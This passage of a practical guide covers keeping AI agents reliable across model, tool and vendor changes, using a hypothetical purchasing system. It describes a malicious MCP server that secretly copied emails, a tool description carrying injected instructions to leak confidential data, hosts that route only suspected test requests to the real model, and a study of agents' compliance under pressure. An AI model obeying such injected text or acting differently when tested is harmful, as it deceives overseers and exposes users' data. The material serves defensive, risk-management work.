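These vendors disclose their fallbacks, but a dishonest host could run a cheaper model all the time and return the requested model's name, since the host fills in that field itself. The substitute might be a distilled model, a smaller one that has learned to imitate the original. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) includes distillation among the changes a hosted model can undergo. *Ventor-QTest* describes a host that detects which requests are probably tests and sends only those to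 the real model. B could easily recognise the buyer's 300 old invoices as a test if they all arrived in one evening.

### A tool that began to copy emails

A tool server's vendor can change its code or the description of what the tool does. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server supplies this description in plain language, and the model uses it to choose tools and fill in their fields. Suppose D changes the amount field from euros to cents and updates the description, but the buyer's own instructions still specify euros. The agent enters 1640, and C receives €16.40. A malicious vendor could also add an instruction to the description telling the agent to include confidential information with each payment.

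The postmark-mcp package let agents send emails through Postmark, an email service. Its developer published it on npm, a public registry of software packages. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that made the developer's own server a hidden recipient of every email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, says that 15 earlier versions worked as they should.

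The tool still sent each message and reported success, so neither the agent nor its users had reason to suspect the tool. Access controls would not have blocked the theft, since the tool needed permission to send emails. In the purchasing system, a similar tool could have leaked every order, price and bank account number that the coordinating agent sent to C.

Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which used its name without permission, and had not published a tool of this kind on npm before the incident. Users had therefore accepted a package that carried Postmark's name but came from someone else, and then accepted a new version because the earlier ones had worked. Better checks could have prevented both mistakes. This is the last-mile betrayal that Reid and colleagues describe, with a tool in place of a trading partner.

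Nobody knows how many emails the developer collected. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day, based on guesses that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643 before the package disappeared from npm, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 every week. Koi also sells software that detects such changes, so it gains from a large estimate. Postmark's statement confirms the extra line, which is better established than the damage.

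After Koi contacted him, the developer deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept sending him emails.

### Better answers in the wrong format

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and many readers concluded that the model had become worse at programming.

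Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had not measured whether the code was correct. The June version had begun to add the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code neatly. The study tried to run each answer exactly as it arrived, so the marks made even correct code fail. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one.

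The critics found a similar flaw in a test of identifying prime numbers. The first version of the study used only primes, so GPT-4's score collapsed when it switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime". Neither version was reliably working out the answer.

A customer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would still have had a broken system in June, even though the objection is right about ability. Programs that use a model's output are often much less flexible than people. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing such systems, lists common problems that include errors in reading JSON (a standard text format for structured data) and lower compliance with a required format after model updates.

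An error that doesn't stop the program is harder to notice. Suppose the old document-reading model turned "€16,40" on a European invoice into "16.40", while the new one keeps the comma. If the buyer's software treats commas as thousands separators and removes them, it reads 1640. The coordinating agent then pays €1,640 for a €16.40 gasket, and D accepts the payment because it is below the limit. An engineer who compared the two models' output by eye might well prefer the new one because it copies the invoice exactly.

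### When the model has not changed

Users often blame the model for changes that have other causes. C might redesign its quotations and put the delivery charge where the price used to be. The document-reading agent then makes more mistakes, although B has changed nothing. An employee at the buyer might edit the agent's instructions and forget to tell anyone. The agent's memory can also change its behaviour. For example, the agent might store a note about one late delivery and then avoid a good supplier for months.

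Ordinary randomness is harder to recognise. A model gives each possible next word a score z, and the software usually picks a word at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores and on a setting called temperature, T:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the agent's next word will name one of two suppliers, and C's score is one point higher than its rival's. The agent chooses C in 73% of runs at temperature T = 1 and in 88% at T = 0.5. If the same order is run twice at T = 1, the agent will choose different suppliers about 39% of the time.

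Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation in a model's output. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a server processes requests from many customers together, and the other requests can affect the arithmetic. Identical requests may also go to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around a steady average. These fluctuations can change the answer when two words are almost equally likely.

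Results vary between repeated runs of an unchanged system, and this replication variance can look a lot like a decline. An agent that handles 100 orders a month and fails on 2% of them will average two failures a month, but it has about a 5% chance of five or more in any one month. Over a year, the chance of at least one such month is about 47%, and whoever has to correct the orders will probably suspect that the vendor has changed something.

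The buyer shouldn't simply dismiss users' suspicions that a model has changed. Users were right about Claude in August 2025 and again in spring 2026, and both times Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing their complaints from normal variation. But vendors rarely publish a detailed account of complaints that proved unfounded, so these cases don't show how often users are right.

To find the cause, the buyer can rerun each saved order several times with the instructions and memory from the original test. If the new results differ from the old ones by no more than repeated runs normally do, the cause is more likely to be new inputs, edited instructions or chance. If they are clearly worse, a component has probably changed. The buyer should also compare results from different days, because a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, or only a few hours of traffic, may not appear in a single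 day's test.

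## Fixing versions and obtaining notice of changes

The buyer can repeat an old test only if it knows which model, settings and tools it used the first time. It should record every part of the system, keep the parts it controls fixed, and get its vendors to announce changes to the rest.

Git, a program that stores successive versions of files, can name a version by branch, tag or hash. A branch name follows the newest version. A tag marks one version, but someone can move it. A hash is a short code that Git computes from the content, so any change to the content produces a different hash. Ristea and Mavroudis count only the hash as stable by design. The alias "A-large" works like a branch, and the snapshot name "A-large-2026-03-10" works like a tag, because it refers to the same model only as long as A keeps its promise. The buyer has no hash for A's model.

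Ristea and Mavroudis also give a formal definition of a stable name. Let i be the name, c the circumstances of a request (such as its date, its region and the type of account), and r(i; c) the configuration that answers it. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if there is a single configuration s such that

r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A name can be stable in one region and not in another, so the buyer should run its tests from the account and region it uses for real orders.

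### A version record for the purchasing system

This is what the buyer might write down on the day of its March test.

| Item | Entry | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent's model | "A-large-2026-03-10" | A's word only |
| Document-reading model | Laboratory's file with hash 7c41…, 16 bits per weight | B's word only |
| Hosts | A and B, EU region, business accounts | The buyer knows the addresses, but what runs there is A's and B's word only |
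| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, medium reasoning effort, maximum answer length | The buyer sends them, but that the hosts apply them is A's and B's word only |
| Buyer's system prompts and memory | Saved copies with hashes | The buyer |
| Vendors' hidden instructions and filters | Not disclosed | A's and B's word only |
| Payment tool package | Version 2.3.1, with hash | The buyer |
| Payment tool's server | "Release 41" | D's word only |
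| Payment tool's description | Saved text with hash | The buyer |
| Sales agent | Version 1.8 on its agent card | C's word only |

The buyer should send every decoding setting explicitly. If it leaves one out, the vendor's default applies, and the vendor can change the default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026.

For tool packages, the buyer can use a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of each package and all its dependencies. The installer then rejects any file with a different hash. A postmark-mcp user who had locked version 1.0.15 would have received the line that copied emails only if they chose to update. A hash doesn't show whether an update is malicious, so someone still has to read the changes. The buyer should also keep its own copy of each package. Ristea and Mavroudis recall that when left-pad, a small package, disappeared from the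 npm registry in 2016, thousands of other programs could no longer be built.

A lockfile does not cover the part of the payment tool that runs on D's server. Each time it connects, the buyer's software can compare the tool's description with the saved text and suspend the tool if they differ. This check would detect the switch from euros to cents if D updated the description, but not if D changed only its code.

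The record, the prompts and the test cases belong in the buyer's own files. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its stored-prompt service and its Evals testing platform on 30 November. A customer that kept its tests only on that platform would have had to move them before testing anything else.

### What a model name promises

In an edition of its API reference from March 2025 or earlier, OpenAI recommended pinned versions (dated snapshots) to customers who want consistent behaviour. It also warned that "changes in prompting and model behavior between snapshots should be expected", and classed these changes as backwards-compatible. A new snapshot can therefore make the coordinating agent choose different suppliers without counting as a breaking change.

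A model's name doesn't always show whether it can later refer to a different version. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "gpt-5.6" as an alias for "gpt-5.6-sol", but neither name has a date. The August 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* called "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" a snapshot, although "latest" suggests that the version can change. Anthropic's replacement for "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" is "claude-sonnet-5-5", which has no date. The buyer should ask whether an undated name can later refer to a different version, and record the answer.

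Even a fixed model name does not specify the whole service. Ristea and Mavroudis concluded from the variation in OpenAI's configuration codes that no name they studied, dated or not, was stable enough to identify one system. A fixed name is still useful because it rules out a planned switch to another model, probably the largest change a buyer will meet in normal use.

### How long a version lasts

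TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists retirement dates taken from the three large vendors' pages on 13 November 2026. Microsoft sets separate terms for the OpenAI models it hosts on its own cloud.

| Vendor or host | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, at least 3 for specialised variants and image models, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | They fail |
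| Anthropic | Earliest possible dates, marked "not sooner than", until it announces a retirement | They fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Earliest possible dates | For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, newer models answer from 1 December 2026 |
| Microsoft | Retirement date set at launch, 18 months ahead | Not covered by the notice terms |

Google's approach keeps customers' programs running, which may be best for a chatbot, but returning an error is safer for an agent that can spend money. If A redirected requests in this way, the name "A-large-2026-03-10" would become an alias on the day that model was retired, and a model the buyer had never tested would get the €2,000 limit.

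OpenAI's notice periods apply unless "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline" (November 2026). Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement with shortened notice". These exceptions are reasonable, since nobody should have to keep a dangerous model running for six months, but they mean a buyer can't treat the notice period as guaranteed.

OpenAI has also given less notice than it promises in its general rule. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. Safety or compliance may have played a part, but OpenAI's list gives no reason, so customers had no way to tell. In one thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a user complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

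The notice policy can also change. In August, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance required it to retire a model early, and it had no separate rule for image models. By November, OpenAI had removed that promise and set a notice period of only three months for image models. A buyer that relies on a published policy should save a dated copy and preferably get the same wording into its contract.

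Employees who use a vendor's app may get much less notice of changes than developers who use its API. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later, with no change to the API at that time.

A buyer can judge whether a notice period is long enough by adding up the time a migration takes. Suppose the buyer needs two weeks to test the new model, three to rewrite instructions and four to run the model under supervision, for a total of nine weeks, or 63 days. Notice of three or six months would be enough, but two weeks would be far too short. Anthropic's stated minimum in 2025 was 60 days, which would have left this buyer three days short.

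OpenAI adds a "shutdown_date" field to a model's entry in its API, so a program can check every day whether the model has a retirement date. This check is more reliable than an email notice, which may go to an employee who has left.

A different host may keep a model available for longer. According to TecAdmin, Amazon and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for Claude models. But switching hosts also requires testing, because the new host may use different software and filters.

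The buyer is in a better position with the document-reading model because its weights are public. If the licence allows, the buyer can download the 140-gigabyte file now and take it to another host should B stop offering the model. Storing the file is cheap, but running the model is expensive because it needs several specialised chips and someone to maintain them. A stored copy therefore makes more sense as a backup than as a reason to leave B.

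### Signed files

A laboratory that publishes weights can also publish their hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. The buyer can compute the hash of its download in a few minutes and compare it with the published one. If a fraudster could have replaced both the file and the hash, the buyer also needs a digital signature. The laboratory signs the hash with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. Signing takes little work, but the laboratory must protect its private key and buyers must obtain the right public key.

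Like the signature on an agent card, a signature on a model file proves the file's origin but not its quality. It also applies only to that exact file. If B converts the weights from 16 bits to 4, the new file has a different hash and the laboratory's signature does not cover it. B could sign the new file and publish the conversion program, so that others could repeat the conversion and check that the hash matches.

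Signed files also can't show which model answered a request, because the buyer receives only the answer. B could download the right file, verify the signature and then run a cheaper model.

A bill of materials is a list of everything that went into a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software, have fields for AI models and datasets. B's list might include the model file and its hash, the serving software and the chip drivers, each with a version number. If researchers found a fault in one version of the serving software, the buyer could see immediately whether B used it. But B writes the list itself and has to update it with every release. Vendors of closed models may also leave out training data and internal software that they consider trade secrets.

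### Attestation of a running model

Hardware attestation comes closest to proving which model answered. It relies on processors that can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a report about it. For the document-reading agent, it could work like this:

1. The buyer's software sends B's machine a new random number.
2. The processor computes a hash of the isolated program. That program computes the hash of the model file as it loads it.
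3. The processor signs both hashes, the random number and the program's public key, using a private key from the chip's manufacturer.
4. The buyer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. It then encrypts the invoice so that only the isolated program can read it.

The random number prevents B from sending an old report. The program's public key connects the report to the answer. Without the key, B could attest one machine and send the invoices to another.

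The buyer or an auditor also has to inspect the program that the expected hash identifies, because a program could report the right model file and use a different one. After this inspection, a matching report is strong evidence that B ran the right weights at the right precision, but it is not evidence that the answer is correct.

Attestation could also work for A's closed model. A would publish the hash of its weights but not the weights. The buyer would learn that September's file was the same as March's, which is enough for its purposes, without learning anything about how the model works. If A's filters and routing ran outside the isolated program, A could still change them without the buyer noticing.

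The main difficulty is organisational. Every software update changes the expected hash, so A would have to publish a new one, someone would have to inspect the update, and each of A's many machines would need its own report. Isolation also slows the machines down, though usually only slightly for large models. Physical access is a more serious weakness. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors by attaching equipment to servers' memory. B has physical access to its own machines, so attestation protects the buyer better against B's mistakes than against determined fraud.

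All of this requires the vendor's cooperation, which a small buyer can hardly demand. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore see attestation and external statistical tests as complementary.

### What to put in a contract

The published notice periods cover retirement. For other changes, the buyer needs a contract, which could require a vendor to:

- give nine weeks' written notice before it changes the weights, precision, hidden instructions, filters or tool interface
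- keep the old and new versions available side by side during that time
- let the buyer test both, with enough capacity to finish the tests
- report urgent security fixes within a day, if it can't announce them in advance
- give notice if its owner changes or one of its own suppliers withdraws

The buyer is unlikely to get all of this from A. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company typically uses custom contracts with large partners, but a firm that buys air filters will probably have to accept standard terms. The buyer has more influence over B, C and D, for which it may be a significant customer.

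The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, describes responsibility for agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). In the purchasing system, the laboratory could find a fault in the document-reading model and tell B, but B could fail to tell anyone else. The contract with B should therefore require B to pass on such warnings.

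A contract can't prevent an unannounced change, but it gives the buyer a claim afterwards. The buyer must then show that something changed, which is difficult without a record of the version in use before the change.

### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to give documentation to those who build AI systems on it, and to keep that documentation up to date. The documentation is meant to give these developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and it will apply from August 2027 to models that were already on the market in August 2025.

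Annex XII of the Act requires the documentation to include the model's intended tasks, its release date, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs, the relevant software versions, and the type and origin of its training data. The buyer probably qualifies to receive this documentation from A, because the buyer builds the coordinating agent and puts it into service for its own use. The documents would fill in several lines of the version record. But the Act sets no notice period before an update and gives the buyer no right to test one.

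The law is less help with the document-reading agent. Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open licence from this duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. The duty also falls on the model's provider, and B doesn't become the provider merely by hosting the laboratory's weights.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification", according to Ristea and Mavroudis. If A disclosed a modification on the day of release, the buyer would still have no time to prepare.

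Even regulators struggle when nobody can identify a version. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

### The case against fixing a version

A fixed version keeps its faults. If A's September snapshot is better at ignoring instructions hidden in invoices, a buyer that stays on the March snapshot remains easier to defraud. For a low-stakes agent, such as one that drafts replies to technicians, an alias is probably better.

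A fixed version is also retired eventually. Judging by the dates in their names, the text models on OpenAI's November list will have lasted about one to two and a half years. A buyer that switches versions only when it has to will make one large change instead of several small ones, and if results get worse, the cause will be harder to find.

The retirement of GPT-5 is an example of such a jump. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 that it would shut the model down on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists several changes that could break a customer's program. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data, shut down on the same day. Two of the replacements lack GPT-5's "minimal" setting for reasoning effort, and GPT-6.2 Sol rejects the setting "none".

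Prices also change when a model is replaced. According to TecAdmin, GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $2 per million output tokens, and its replacement costs $1 and $5. A buyer using 20 million input and 2 million output tokens a month would pay $30 instead of $9. The extra $21 is trivial next to one €1,640 order, so retesting is a bigger concern for this buyer than the price.

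The recommended replacement also kept changing. For GPT-5 it was GPT-5.6 Sol in August, GPT-6.1 Sol in November and GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December. According to endoflife.date, which tracks product releases, GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November, 24 days before the shutdown. A buyer that needs nine weeks could not have waited for it and should have picked a replacement by early October, tested that one and ignored newer releases until the move was complete.

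For agents that spend money, the best compromise is to fix the version and set an expiry date for it. The buyer might plan to move to a newer version twice a year, and sooner if a vendor announces a relevant security fix. The buyer should keep the model name in a single configuration file, as TecAdmin recommends, so that changing it takes one line and the time goes into testing.

### When a vendor withdraws its models

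A dated snapshot doesn't help if the vendor stops supplying the customer. Cursor, a programming tool, offered its users models from several companies, including OpenAI. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed to cut off access on 12 November.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with OpenAI. Its agreement with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. The 76 days were "the maximum notice provided by our contract", but less than half the six months that OpenAI's public policy promises before it retires most models. OpenAI also refused to supply Cursor with new models during the notice period.

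The immediate damage would have been limited. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of user traffic. Users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. A company that had built its work around one of those models would still have had to set up and test the new connection.

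The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without giving a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company has published the details or the price, and OpenAI has not explained the reversal.

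Cursor's customers had no part in these negotiations. A customer that needed nine weeks to migrate would have had 13 days to choose a replacement. The migration turned out to be unnecessary, so a customer that waited was lucky, but from 12 November to 2 December it had access with no known end date.

The buyer could face the same problem if it used A's model through a consultancy's software package and a rival of A bought the consultancy. The buyer should find out which of its components depend on a contract between two other companies. For those, it can open its own account with A in advance and keep another vendor's model as a backup that has already passed its tests.

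## Testing a new version before it takes over

Suppose vendor A announces that it will retire the March snapshot, and the buyer picks the September one to replace it. A's benchmark scores will probably show that the new snapshot is better in general. The buyer has a narrower question, which is whether the coordinating agent can do the same job on the new snapshot and keep its €2,000 limit. It can find out in six steps:

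1. Run the old version twice on the same cases, to see how much its results vary.
2. Run the new version on those cases, with the same instructions, memory and tools.
3. Read every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.
4. Run the new version beside the old one on live orders, without letting it act.
5. Give the new version a small share of real orders.
6. Accept it, accept it for some kinds of order, or reject it.

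### How much the old version varies

Before the buyer blames a difference on the new version, it needs to know how much the old version's results vary from run to run. If the old version gets a case right with probability s, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is s(1 − s). An agent with a 90% chance of getting each of 1,000 cases right will go from right to wrong on about 90 of them between two runs of the same snapshot. An agent that always gets the same 900 cases right has the same average, but none of its cases will go from right to wrong.

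Suppose the buyer runs the March snapshot twice on the same 1,000 cases, and 12 go from right to wrong while 12 others go from wrong to right. A comparison with the September snapshot will then probably show a dozen or so changes in each direction that the new version didn't cause. The buyer has to do this repeat run before A retires the March snapshot.

### How a better average can hide new failures

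The buyer now runs the September snapshot on the same 1,000 cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The average has risen from 90% to 92%, but the new version has made 50 new mistakes while correcting 70 of the old one's. These 50 are negative flips, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

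Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides by all cases, which gives 5% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old version got right, which gives 5.6%. The gap is larger when the old version was often wrong, so a buyer comparing published rates should check which calculation each one uses.

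The average also does not reflect what each mistake costs. If the 70 corrected mistakes would have cost €20 each and the 50 new ones cost €200 each, the update saves €1,400 but adds €10,000 in new costs.

New mistakes are often more dangerous than old ones because the buyer has arranged its checks around the old ones. It may send custom orders to an employee because the March snapshot handles them badly, but leave routine reorders unchecked. If the 50 flips are all routine reorders, nobody will catch them. Echterhoff and colleagues describe the same problem for people, who form an idea of what a model can do and have to revise it after each update.

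They would also count cases where both versions are wrong in different ways. For example, when a scan is illegible, the old document-reading model might leave the delivery date blank, and the buyer's software then prompts an employee to fill it in. If the new model enters a plausible but wrong date instead, accuracy hasn't changed, but nobody will catch the mistake.

The buyer should run each of the 50 flips about five more times on both versions. A flip is real if the old version is right every time and the new one never is, and luck if both are right about half the time. Someone then has to read the real ones. Some will be formatting faults that a line of code can fix, and in a few the new version may be right and the buyer's answer key out of date. After rewriting the agent's instructions to fix the rest, the buyer should also test the new instructions on fresh cases, since instructions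 that fix 50 known cases may not help with the next 50.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the old version gets 95% of orders right, and the buyer wants to notice if the new one gets only 92%. If it tests each version on a different set of cases, the number it needs for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if there is one. The result is

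n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

so the buyer needs about 1,055 cases for each version, or 2,110 runs. With only 300 cases for each, it could reliably detect a fall of about six points but not three.

The buyer can usually manage with fewer if both versions get the same cases. Some orders are hard for any model, and in an unpaired test one version may get more of them by chance. Pairing removes this source of error. Let b be the share of cases that only the old version gets right, and c the share that only the new one gets right. The formula becomes

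n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If b is 4% and c is 1%, the fall is again three points, but the buyer needs only 428 cases, or 856 runs. Pairing helps more when the two versions tend to fail the same cases. If they failed independently, b would be 7.6% and c would be 4.6%, and the formula would again give 1,055 cases.

In the example with 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a gain of 4.1. So the buyer can't be quite sure that the new version is better on average, but it can rule out a fall of more than a point. For a buyer that has to replace its model anyway, ruling out a large fall is more useful than proving a gain. The buyer should choose the largest fall it would tolerate and check that the interval excludes it. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test will often miss a real one.

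These calculations cover average performance on ordinary orders. Forged invoices need a separate test set, and even 50 results without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

### Negative flips in published updates

Negative flips are common in real updates, at least for small models. Sheng and Lu studied six updates of open-weight models, spanning about two years of releases. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 tasks. In each of the five updates within a model family, the new version failed between 10 and 17 of the tasks that the old one had solved, or at least 8% of them.

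One flip came from a question about a teacher who has five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 gave the right weekly total, $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the total you get if you count only one weekday instead of five.

All the models in the main comparison had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. A large commercial model may well lose fewer answers. They also took one answer from each version, at temperature zero, so their figures don't separate firm changes from cases where either answer was almost equally likely.

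Sheng and Lu looked for signs that could predict a flip. On multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, the best sign was the new model's low confidence. On harder maths and code, comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same answer helped more often. No sign was best for every update, and combining several rarely helped. The flips weren't simply the cases that were hardest for the old model, so a buyer can't save money by retesting only those.

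A good predictor would let the buyer send risky cases back to the old version, as Sheng and Lu show in a small trial. The method requires the probabilities inside both models. B could supply these for the document-reading agent, but A doesn't expose them for its closed model. The method also stops working once the old version is retired.

Replacing other components can cause the same problem. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips when a company replaces its retriever, the component that finds documents for a model to read. The buyer should therefore use the same procedure for a new text scanner or a new release of the payment tool.

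### Training a new version to keep old answers

A developer can try to prevent negative flips during training. Early work, from 2021, dealt with image and text classifiers. One method combined several models, which evens out their individual errors but takes more compute to run. Another was distillation, in which the new model is trained partly to imitate the old one.

Echterhoff and colleagues extended this to language models that write text. Many companies take a general model and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for their own task. When the general model changes, they have to train the adapter again. The method starts with the new adapter and trains it further on the same examples. This training moves the adapter's predictions towards the new model's probabilities wherever it predicts the correct next word, and towards the old model's wherever it doesn't, since the old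 model may have been right. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on a test of language understanding, but the reduction was typically smaller.

Later work addresses narrower problems. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Extra categories tend to shrink the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, so a small shift in scores can make the classifier choose the wrong one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer, with a limit on how many formerly correct answers it may lose. The model either keeps its original answer or declines. This would suit invoices, where a missing price is usually better than a wrong one.

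The buyer can't retrain A's model, but it can ask A whether it measures negative flips between snapshots, and on what tasks. The buyer could also pay B to train a compatibility adapter for the document-reading model. For a few hundred invoices a month, though, it is probably cheaper to fix the instructions and give the remaining cases to an employee.

### Testing decisions under pressure

Replaying ordinary orders won't show how the agent behaves when someone pressures it. An experiment that Kang and colleagues published in November 2026 offers a way to test this. They gave three open-weight models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) the same persona and memory, and compared what each one promised with what it did.

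The persona described an assistant for whom rules were not negotiable. The memory recorded three occasions on which it had resisted pressure, such as a manager's request to skip a verification step. The researchers took one scenario from each of 12 regulated fields. Each came with four kinds of pressure (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, or a claim that the rule didn't apply) and two forms of the system prompt, for a total of 96 items. Each run had three turns:

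1. The researchers asked how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. They presented the scenario and its options, and the agent chose one.
3. They challenged the choice and recorded the agent's final decision.

Each of the three models answered all 96 items five times under each of four conditions: with the persona and memory, with both again in a fresh session, without them, and with an added note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its values had not. There were 5,760 runs in total. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers.

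| Model | Stated commitment, out of 5 | Complied under pressure | Difference in a fresh session | Effect of persona and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 93.8% | 0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Gemma4-31B | 4.98 | 97.1% | 0.8 points | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 94.5% | 0.2 points | +1.2 points |

Every model scored at least 4 for stated commitment in every run, even without the persona. Their decisions differed more:

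| Replacement | Difference in compliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

The effect of replacing a model depended on which two models were involved. An operator that moved from GLM to DeepSeek would have seen no clear change, while one that moved from Gemma to either of the others would have lost some compliance. But the interval for GLM and DeepSeek includes a difference of 3.5 points, so the experiment didn't establish that they behave alike.

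Gemma had the lowest compliance rate without the persona and memory, at 91.2% of runs, and the highest with them. The effect was largest, at 10 percentage points, when someone argued that the rule didn't apply, though each subgroup had only 120 runs per condition. The note about changed infrastructure made no measurable difference to any model, so a buyer can't count on preserving an agent's behaviour by telling it to carry on as before.

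Using a single judge model is a serious limitation. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, changing the judge moved the average score for identical answers by 12.5 points, far more than any gap between models here. But that judge graded free prose, while GPT-OSS-120B mostly had to recognise which option an agent had picked, which requires less judgment.

Kang and colleagues left out 80 final decisions that the judge couldn't classify, 60 of them from GLM. Counting GLM's as compliant would have raised its rate by only about 0.2 points, but counting them as violations would have lowered it by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The gap between GLM and Gemma might therefore be larger than the table shows. The 96 items also share 12 scenarios, so the 5,760 runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

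All three replacements in the experiment switched to a different model family, so the experiment is more useful as a test method than as an estimate of how much change the buyer should expect from A. The buyer can copy the method by adding pressure to some of its replays. For example, a technician could insist that an order is urgent and ask the agent to skip the second quotation.

### Live orders

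Old orders don't contain this month's prices or C's latest invoice template, so the buyer can test the new version on live orders in shadow mode. Both versions receive the same orders, but only the old one acts. The buyer connects the new version to a dummy payment tool, gives it no real credentials and keeps its memory in a separate copy. Someone then compares the two versions' decisions.

Comparing the two versions on the same inputs works well for reading an invoice or choosing a supplier, but less well for negotiation. If the old version asks C's sales agent for delivery on Tuesday and the new one would have asked for a discount, C's agent replies only about delivery. The buyer can compare the two versions' first messages, but after that the new version is working from replies to the old version's requests.

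Next, the new version handles a small share of real orders, which engineers call a canary deployment. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers et al., 2026) describes this sequence for robots. A new version of a skill passes a check and a shadow replay, then runs for a trial period while software monitors its results. If the results are good enough, the new version takes over. Otherwise, the old one returns.

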